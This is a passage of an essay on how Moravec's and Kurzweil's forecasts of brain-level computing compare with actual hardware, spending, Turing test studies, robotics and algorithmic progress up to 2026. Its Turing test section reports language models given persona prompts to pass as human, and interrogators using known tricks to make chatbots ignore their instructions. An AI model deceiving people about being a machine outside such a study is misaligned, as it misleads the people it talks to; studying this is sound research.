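A machine's rated speed, or theoretical peak, assumes that every arithmetic circuit is busy in every cycle, which almost never happens. On Linpack, a test that suits supercomputers well, TOP500 lists LineShine at 80% of its peak and the American machines El Capitan and Aurora at 64% and 51%. TOP500 also reports results on HPCG, which is closer to many scientific simulations and spends most of its time moving data. LineShine also holds the HPCG record, with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but that is 1% of its Linpack speed. Neural network training comes much closer to the rated speed than HPCG does. Meta reported that its chips reached 38% to 43% of their rated speed when it trained the largest Llama 3 model.

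If the computing work needed to match a brain's abilities is like training a neural network, real machines need two or three times the rated speed in the table. If it is more like the HPCG benchmark, they may need a hundred times the speed in the table. Brain simulations that send scattered signals between millions of neurons are probably closer to HPCG.

### Too little memory

Memory is a bigger problem for the claim that a home computer has reached brain level. Moravec's rule was one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 32,000 megabytes. It runs at 52 million to 105 million MIPS, depending on how one counts, so it would need about 1,600 to 3,300 times as much memory to meet the rule.

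Moravec explained the rule by the time a computer takes to run through its whole memory once. He thought one second suited machines that deal with people. By his measure, the RTX 5090 takes less than a thousandth of a second. He had noticed that video processors, which include graphics cards, were an exception to the rule, so the ratio might not have surprised him. But he did not expect the home computer that matched a brain to be one of the exceptions.

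Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take the memory of 3,125 RTX 5090 graphics cards, which would have cost over 6 million dollars at launch. Five large hard drives could hold the same data for far less money, but reading it once would take 22 hours at a typical speed of 250 megabytes a second per drive.

Data-centre hardware gets around the memory problem by using many chips. According to NVIDIA (2025), each Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, and a standard rack contains 72 of them. Five racks could therefore hold a byte for every synapse. Their combined 4-bit rating would be 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 540 times Kurzweil's figure for a brain, so storing that many synapses in fast memory means buying far more arithmetic capacity than Kurzweil thought necessary. Lux, a new American supercomputer ranked 14th in the world, has 1.1 million gigabytes across more than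 4,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is eleven times the memory needed for a byte per synapse.

Anyone who counts synapses to get the 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ operations a second should also count them to estimate memory, and by that standard no 1,000-dollar computer is close to the brain. However, nobody has shown that a machine needs a byte for every synapse or an operation for every spike to match human abilities, and leading language models have far fewer weights than a brain has synapses.

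### Getting the numbers to the processor

The RTX 5090 can fetch 1.79 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At 8-bit precision, it could do about 470 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program has to use each number it fetches hundreds of times to run the card at full speed.

By contrast, when the card runs a language model for a single user, it fetches each weight, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and moves on to the next. With 8-bit weights, this limits it to about 3.6 × 10¹² operations a second, which is 0.4% of its rating and below even the lowest brain figure in the table. Companies avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once, so that each weight they fetch contributes to hundreds of answers. This makes data centres more efficient, but it doesn't speed up a model that one person runs on their own machine.

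The brain largely avoids the problem because a synapse both stores its strength and acts on the signal. A computer that imitated the brain would have to fetch a synapse's strength each time a spike arrived. At Carlsmith's firing rates, 10¹⁴ synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ spikes a second. If each strength takes up one byte, the computer would have to fetch between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ bytes a second. The RTX 5090 can fetch between a fiftieth and a fifth of that. The five racks could fetch at least 29 times the required amount, since each of their chips can fetch up to 8 trillion bytes a second.

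### Hundreds of watts against twenty

The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, about 29 times as much as a brain. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second, it does about 27 times as much computation per watt as the card does at 32-bit precision, but less than twice as much as the card does at 4-bit precision. If the brain does 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure, its advantage is ten times larger in both cases.

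Computers have been closing this gap quickly. In 2005, BlueGene/L used 716,000 watts to do 136.8 trillion operations a second. Twenty years later, a gaming card can reach about three-quarters of that speed with less than a thousandth of the power, although its rating is a theoretical maximum for operations on shorter numbers. LineShine uses 42 million watts, as much power as two million brains.

Power consumption hardly affects when people can buy brain-level hardware, but it does affect how they can use it. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, running the card constantly for three years would cost about 2,300 dollars in electricity, more than its launch price. Moravec wanted the computer to fit inside a robot. A two-kilowatt-hour battery, roughly what current humanoid robots carry, would run the card for about three and a half hours if the robot used no power to move.

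### Spending grew faster than prices fell

Moravec and Kurzweil projected how much computing a fixed sum would buy. Developers of leading AI models did not keep to a fixed sum. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while a doubling of price-performance every two and a half years amounts to growth of only 1.32 times a year. The split by logarithms is

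log 1.32 / log 5 ≈ 17%.

Cheaper computation therefore explains about 17% of the growth. The rest came mainly from developers buying more chips, and partly from longer training runs and fuller use of each chip. Epoch AI's own account is similar. The 17% is approximate because a move to shorter number formats can make chips look like better value without changing their 32-bit ratings.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reached a similar result in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The computing speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Speed therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, and speed per dollar improved by about 26% a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in speed. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips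 that cost about $7 billion in total.

Falling chip prices alone would not have let researchers train GPT-3 or GPT-4 by 2025; they also had to use many more chips. In 2012, training AlexNet took two gaming cards about six days. An RTX 5090 at launch cost a little more than those two cards did, even allowing for inflation. In six days, at 40% of its 16-bit rating, it could do about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 90 times as much as AlexNet used. That is enough to train the original transformer about six times, but it is only about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3 and less than 1/400,000 of that used for GPT-4.

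The largest machines have since grown far beyond what an individual could buy. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In November 2026, the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks together had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, had the equivalent of 2.1 million between them. At the H100's release price, 2.1 million would cost about 72 billion dollars, although newer chips provide the same speed for less.

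TOP500 includes little of this growth, because most of the new hardware goes into commercial data centres whose operators never submit results. Only 27 new machines joined the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). All 500 machines together performed 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on Linpack. The two largest AI sites have a combined 32-bit rating about seven times as high. This compares theoretical speed with speed measured in a more demanding format, so the true ratio is smaller, but the supercomputer column in the first table clearly no longer describes the largest machines that AI developers use.

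Moravec dismissed big machines as too expensive for imitating one person, but a company can copy a trained model and sell its work to millions of customers, which justifies a much larger investment. Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected factory supercomputers to train his robots, but imagined them only about 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. The two largest AI sites average about 2.5 million times the 8-bit speed of an RTX 5090.

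"Hardware progress" is therefore an ambiguous explanation for progress in AI. If it means that chips got cheaper, it explains only a modest part of the growth in compute. That part still matters, because the chips for a given amount of computing would have cost almost 40 times as much in 2025 at 2012 price-performance. If it means that developers used more compute, it includes their decisions to spend more, which depended partly on what AI could already do. Companies built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips only after larger training runs had produced better models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Moravec's price curve leaves out this effect because it treats growth in computing power as independent of progress in AI.

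## Did human-level ability arrive with the hardware?

Moravec and Kurzweil expected human-level ability to arrive some years after brain-level hardware. Kurzweil's main forecast for ability is for 2029 and Moravec's is for 2040, so neither date has passed. By late 2026, machines were well ahead of most expectations at tasks done with words and symbols but well behind Moravec's schedule at manual tasks.

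### The Turing test so far

The best evidence on Kurzweil's forecast comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should pick the AI as the person about half the time.

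Some models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine. Jones and Bergen then repeated the study with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Dolan (2026) reports the results of the longer games in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

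| AI system | Time limit | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
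| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than they picked the real people when it was given the persona, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 could evidently imitate a person, but only when the prompt specified what kind of person to imitate.

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted.

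Kurzweil's terms are much stricter. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains the rules of his bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who thinks no machine will pass by 2029. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours, according to the terms reproduced in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, the interrogator had fifteen minutes for two witnesses, about a sixteenth of the time per witness that Kurzweil's judges get.

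Kurzweil has argued for a hard Turing test. In 2014 he rejected the claims made for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he doubted that a fifteen-minute test would be enough. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a forum post about the study, also wanted further conditions met before anyone declared that AI had passed.

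Longer interviews would probably matter mostly because a judge with two hours could try many ways to expose a chatbot. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried well-known tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. The fifteen-minute results are encouraging for Kurzweil, but they don't settle his bet.

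Failing the test would not show that a machine lacks human ability either. Some interrogators correctly identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know, so a machine has to feign ignorance to pass. The test therefore partly measures how well a machine can pretend, although Kurzweil wanted it to measure intelligence.

### Mathematics came early

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, though full validation could take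 years.

Todd's forecast for mathematics was also too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September. But he correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Moravec's forecast for 2040 covers every job, so excelling at mathematics fulfils only a small part of it.

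### Robots are behind schedule

Moravec expected chores to come first, with his lizard-like robots doing them by 2010 or, in a later version of the prediction, by 2020. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, publishes a yearly scorecard of his technology predictions. The Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* describes his scorecard of 1 January 2026.

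Brooks wrote that nobody had built a robot with human-like dexterity. People can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects at once with one hand. Walking robots fall over, need help getting up and are heavy enough to be dangerous to anyone nearby. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not appear before 2028. He now thinks "no general purpose solution" is in sight. He also thinks that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is at least two decades away.

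Brooks makes robots for factories and warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in an alternative to humanoids. Other evidence from 2025 mostly fits his account, although it shows more progress than he emphasises. A wheeled robot from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but often made mistakes. The robot maker 1X began taking orders for a 20,000-dollar household humanoid, but planned to have employees control it remotely for chores it had not learned. Robots do much better in places designed for them, such as warehouses. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025.

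Driving is somewhere in between. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver, but they sometimes request help from people at a remote centre to choose between paths. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and so many cars requested help at once that they blocked junctions. Waymo says its cars are still fully autonomous because the onboard system always controls the vehicle. Brooks thinks this stretches the original meaning of "self-driving".

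By Moravec's estimates, slow hardware does not explain most of this. He estimated that a monkey-like robot would need 5 million MIPS. A consumer graphics card reached that speed in 2016, even counting a combined multiplication and addition as a single instruction. Ten years later, no household robot can climb and grasp anything like as well as a monkey. Moravec said it would count against his view if robots still lacked animal skills once computers could match the whole brain. By his figure, computers have only just reached that point, so it is a little early to apply that test.

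### Does this confirm Moravec's paradox?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people consider difficult, such as chess and abstract reasoning, are relatively easy for computers, while things a one-year-old does without effort are very hard for them. Moravec's explanation, as summarised by the Spanish-language news site Infobae, is that evolution has had millions of years to refine perception and movement, which have become automatic. Abstract thought is much more recent, and so should be easier to reproduce.

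Systems that can solve research-level mathematics but can't reliably wash a person seem to strongly confirm Moravec's paradox. But the paradox doesn't fit perception very well. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs in 2012, long before any program could write a good mathematical proof in ordinary language. The success of language models is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's view of how machines would come to reason. His robot schedule put humanlike reasoning last, after several generations had learned to deal with the physical world, and language models skipped those generations. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether this undermines the idea that human-level intelligence needs a body.

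Flexible reasoning arrived with some of the largest training runs ever made, which is another problem for the idea that abstract thought is a thin, recent layer on top of perception. If abstract thought were such a layer, it should need little computation. McCarthy's generation hoped to reproduce it on small machines, and Moravec thought this was plausible for reasoning.

The availability of data may explain better than evolution why AI gained language before dexterity. The internet holds trillions of written words but hardly any recordings of the forces in a hand as it does up a button. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more of it. If Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right, dexterity will also need much more computation or much better methods. We can't yet tell from current robots which explanation is right, because they have had little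 data or computation compared with language models.

### What Moravec thinks now

In July 2026, *New York* magazine published a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans asked Moravec whether his 1988 prediction still held, and Moravec answered that things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

Moravec conceded one important mistake. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the profile, explains that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules, each programmed for a particular ability. Instead, neural networks learned their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, metres from Moravec's office, and Moravec had considered the work a dead end. He joked to Kagan-Kans that Hinton's silly ideas had suddenly passed the Turing test.

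The mistake is a little surprising, because Moravec's 1998 paper described programs for reading text that learned everything from examples. He evidently saw learning as a way to build individual modules and did not expect one network to acquire many abilities at once. He was broadly right that AI lacked computing power, but he dismissed the methods that turned out to use it best.

Kagan-Kans criticized Moravec's forecasting method because he considered its estimate of the brain's computing power dubious and because computing power had grown unevenly since 1988. He still called Moravec's emphasis on computing power brilliant and thought the prediction had proved accurate.

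### Running a brain and training one

The early forecasts mostly compared computers with a working adult brain, which is a comparison of the computation needed to run a system. Modern AI takes an enormous amount of computation to train but comparatively little to run.

Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, has 49 billion active parameters, the weights that take part in producing any one token. At two FLOP for each, a token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. At 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks, the model needs

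10¹¹ FLOP per token × 100 tokens a second = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is 1% of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and a tenth of Moravec's. Training looks very different. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs, over its first thirty years or so,

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the equivalent of twenty such lifetimes, and Grok 4's took the equivalent of about 500. But Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain would put GPT-4's training anywhere from a fifth of a lifetime to 2,000 lifetimes. Whichever estimate is used, the ratio of a language model's computation to a person's is far higher when the model is learning than when it is running.

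Language models also need far more text than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many. But LeCun also counts everything a child sees, and by that measure the child and the model take in similar amounts of data in bytes. A child may therefore learn language from so few words partly because it already knows a lot about the world. It also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a model starts with random weights.

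Moravec imagined a factory supercomputer for training robots. For a robot with 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, about a seventh of what training GPT-4 took. But he didn't account for this computation in his predicted dates.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised the forecast to focus on training in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used several quantities from biology as anchors and gave each a probability.

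| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
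| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after about a generation | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The horizon is how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback on every token, while a system learning to run a company might have to run for months to produce a single training example. Other things being equal, training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much computation.

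The evolution anchor is a rough estimate. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals, mostly tiny, were alive at any time and that their nervous systems averaged 10⁴ FLOP/s each. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years (about 10¹⁶ seconds). Matching that total would take about 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Cotra then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce these requirements, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. In August 2022 she brought her own median forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. In a discussion published in November 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was thirteen years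 away, or about 2036.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized all forecasts of this kind in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the resources a brain uses don't determine what a machine with a different design needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought the compute needed depends on how well the designers understand intelligence and falls as they learn more. Forecasters would therefore have to know which methods people will invent, and they can't learn that from biology.

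The analogy is good, but scaling laws show that computation is more closely connected with ability than electrical power is. They do not show how much computation produces human-level ability, and on that question the objection has held up well. Mistral Large 4 runs on about 1% of Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation. Grok 4 was trained with 500 lifetimes' worth of computation and did not transform the economy, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low as an estimate of how much training computation is sufficient.

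Yudkowsky's reasoning was stronger than his historical example. He said Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010, but Moravec only ever gave that date for the processing power, so he is not an example of this method predicting human-level AI too early. The essayist Scott Alexander repeated the error in his 2022 review of the dispute, which the wiki page *Hans Moravec* quotes, and added that Moravec got the processing power "almost exactly right".

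Yudkowsky also invoked "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. It is named after Charles Platt, the journalist who interviewed Moravec for *Wired*. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it. But Moravec and Kurzweil don't fit the pattern. Platt (1995) reported Moravec's date as 2040 in *Superhumanism*, and that is still Moravec's best-known date. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999.

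Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that he found the anchors more useful as rough upper bounds than as exact predictions. If somebody invents a much better method, AI arrives sooner than the anchors suggest. On this reading, most of Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI earlier, as Yudkowsky himself did. The reply is strongest for the evolution anchor, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. Even so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a strict upper bound, because it includes only the computation inside nervous systems and omits the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

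Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, did not fully endorse either side. Cotra's later revisions suggest that the anchors were only a starting point. Over two years, she moved her median forecast about twelve years earlier, mainly because she reconsidered how AI systems would learn and how capable they would have to be.

### The right reason, or luck?

Moravec was broadly right that methods would begin to work once researchers had enough computing power, though few of his colleagues believed him. This happened in vision, speech and language.

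The predicted dates, however, depended on how quickly the amount of computing a fixed sum could buy would grow. GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much compute as AlexNet. If AI developers had kept to AlexNet's budget, with price-performance doubling every two and a half years and no improvement in methods, they could not have afforded a training run of that size until the mid-2070s. With a thousand times that budget, they would still have had to wait until around 2050. GPT-4 appeared in 2023 because companies spent far more, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's price curves were not meant to predict spending.

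Other errors had the opposite effect. Moravec expected chips to improve faster than they did, and his dates did not allow for the computing power needed for training. He also expected robots to lead the way, but machines that handle only text turned out to be capable of a great deal of intellectual work. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so luck played a large part in the timing.

Kurzweil's case is similar, since winning his bet would not show that he was right about where the software comes from. It would also give little support to his forecast for 2045, which extends the same price curve for another sixteen years.

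## How much of the measured progress came from algorithms?

Moravec's and Kurzweil's price curves left out both better algorithms and higher spending. A simple way to separate the gains from algorithms and hardware is to run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one.

### Swapping old and new programs

Chess suits this test because many old programs still run and the Elo rating system measures how well they play. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

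In 2019 Michael Hippke tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in about 10,000 games against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. He imitated older computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that it played at Kasparov's 1997 level of 2,850 points with 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 1994 desktop computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS, so with better software it could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

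Hippke estimates that better chess algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. This estimate compares Stockfish with the best programs for ordinary computers. Comparing Stockfish with Deep Blue gives a much larger factor, since Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, 44,000 times as much as Stockfish needs. But Deep Blue relied on sheer computing power, so Hippke's comparison is fairer to the programmers of the 1990s.

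The gap between old and new programs shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Stockfish 8 would also have been hard to write in 1994. Its developers test each proposed change over thousands of games on volunteers' computers, so part of its strength comes from later hardware.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment that convincingly answered the question in the title. Hippke tried running the 1997 version of Fritz on a new machine, but it did not work with modern testing software. Another old program, Rebel 6.0, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much.

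He therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, processors costing less than 1,000 dollars became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for

log 32 / (log 32 + log 8) ≈ 63%.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50% to 70% of the gain in rating points to algorithms, but the calculation seems to contain a mistake. Running the old version eight times as fast added 189 points. To get the hardware share, Hippke divided this by the gap between the old and new versions, which is 379 points in a public ranking and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Those gaps apparently compare the programs on similar hardware, so they leave out the benefit of faster computers. Adding the 189 points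 to each gap gives the total progress and raises the share for algorithms to between 67% and 77%. All the games were very fast, and slower games might give a different result.

Outside chess, tests that swap old and new software and hardware show a more even split between gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made programs for two kinds of planning problem 9 and 50 times as fast, while better hardware made them 20 times as fast. But a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware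 on moderately large problems, and that many had barely improved.

The closest thing to a swap for neural networks is an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that LeCun and his colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 examples. Training originally took three days on a workstation. On Karpathy's laptop it took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

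The rebuilt network misread 4.1% of the test digits. Karpathy kept its size the same but trained it with modern methods, including dropout and rectified linear units, and the error rate fell to 1.6%. Training on seven times as many digits reduced it to about 1.3%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from methods that would have worked in 1989, but they required more computation. The modern version went through the training examples 80 times instead of 23, which would have taken the old workstation more than ten days. Finding the methods by trial and error would have taken much longer.

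### How much compute does the same score take?

Swapping in old designs becomes expensive with modern AI, because they have to be trained at modern scale. Most researchers instead measure how much training compute it took to reach a given level of performance at different dates.

In an early measurement published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained well-known image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet had used in 2012, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. They found faster progress in translation, where the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, a fall of about four times each year. These measurements are direct, but they only cover levels of performance that the older systems had reached.

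Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted a formula to more than a hundred image-recognition models from the preceding decade. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is four to 25 months, equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.4 and eight each year. Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of this progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

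Ho and his co-authors applied the same approach to language. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. Their formula adds time to the scaling law from Hoffmann's team:

L = A/(N × e^(pt))ᵃ + B/(D × e^(qt))ᵇ.

As before, L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The time in years is t, and p and q are the rates at which better methods make each weight and each token more useful. A later model therefore has a lower loss than an earlier one with the same N and D. Because compute is proportional to N × D, better methods multiply effective compute by e^(p + q) each year. In the fit, p + q is about 1, so the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. That means it halved every eight months, with a confidence interval of about five to 14 months.

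Extending this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 from better methods. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Together they multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion, and the methods' share on a logarithmic scale is

log 22,000 / log 22,000,000,000 ≈ 42%.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large, or even one of 10,000, between two models. The comparison would require a language model trained in 2014 on an enormous amount of compute, and nobody trained one.

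The researchers also used Shapley values to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contributed to the actual improvement between particular models. This method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of introducing the factors. By this measure, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Better methods account for about 41% of the improvement between a simple recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but only 5% between a transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 used much the same design on a larger scale, and there had been little time to develop new methods.

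The formula can also estimate the effect of a single invention. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to almost two years of average progress, though the confidence interval runs from 3 to 46. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between weights and training text reduced the compute needed for the largest models by another factor of two to four.

### Estimates from recent models

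The text-prediction scores that Ho's team used are a weak guide to skills such as programming or solving mathematics problems. Tests of those skills become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models often have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. The scale gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model is expected to score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided scores from other models link the tests they did take.

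The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share the same methods and data. This gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

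e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The weak point in the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models. With the value from Llama 2, algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1, by a factor of about 20. The estimate is higher when extra compute adds less capability, because better methods must then account for more of the progress. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

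In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method and got a higher rate. For each of several capability levels, he picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

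"Catch-up" in the title means matching what an earlier model could do. This can be much easier than using the same compute to go beyond the best existing models. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The compute used for the larger model usually isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

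A reader objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers were thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level, the next one to match it looks like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 with much less estimated compute only about a week later, too soon for better methods developed in that time to explain the difference. At that level, Scher's line implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

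Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. The reader conceded that the two models had not driven the result. Their remaining disagreement was fairly small. Scher expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, while the reader's forecast for one capability level implied about a 13-fold improvement.

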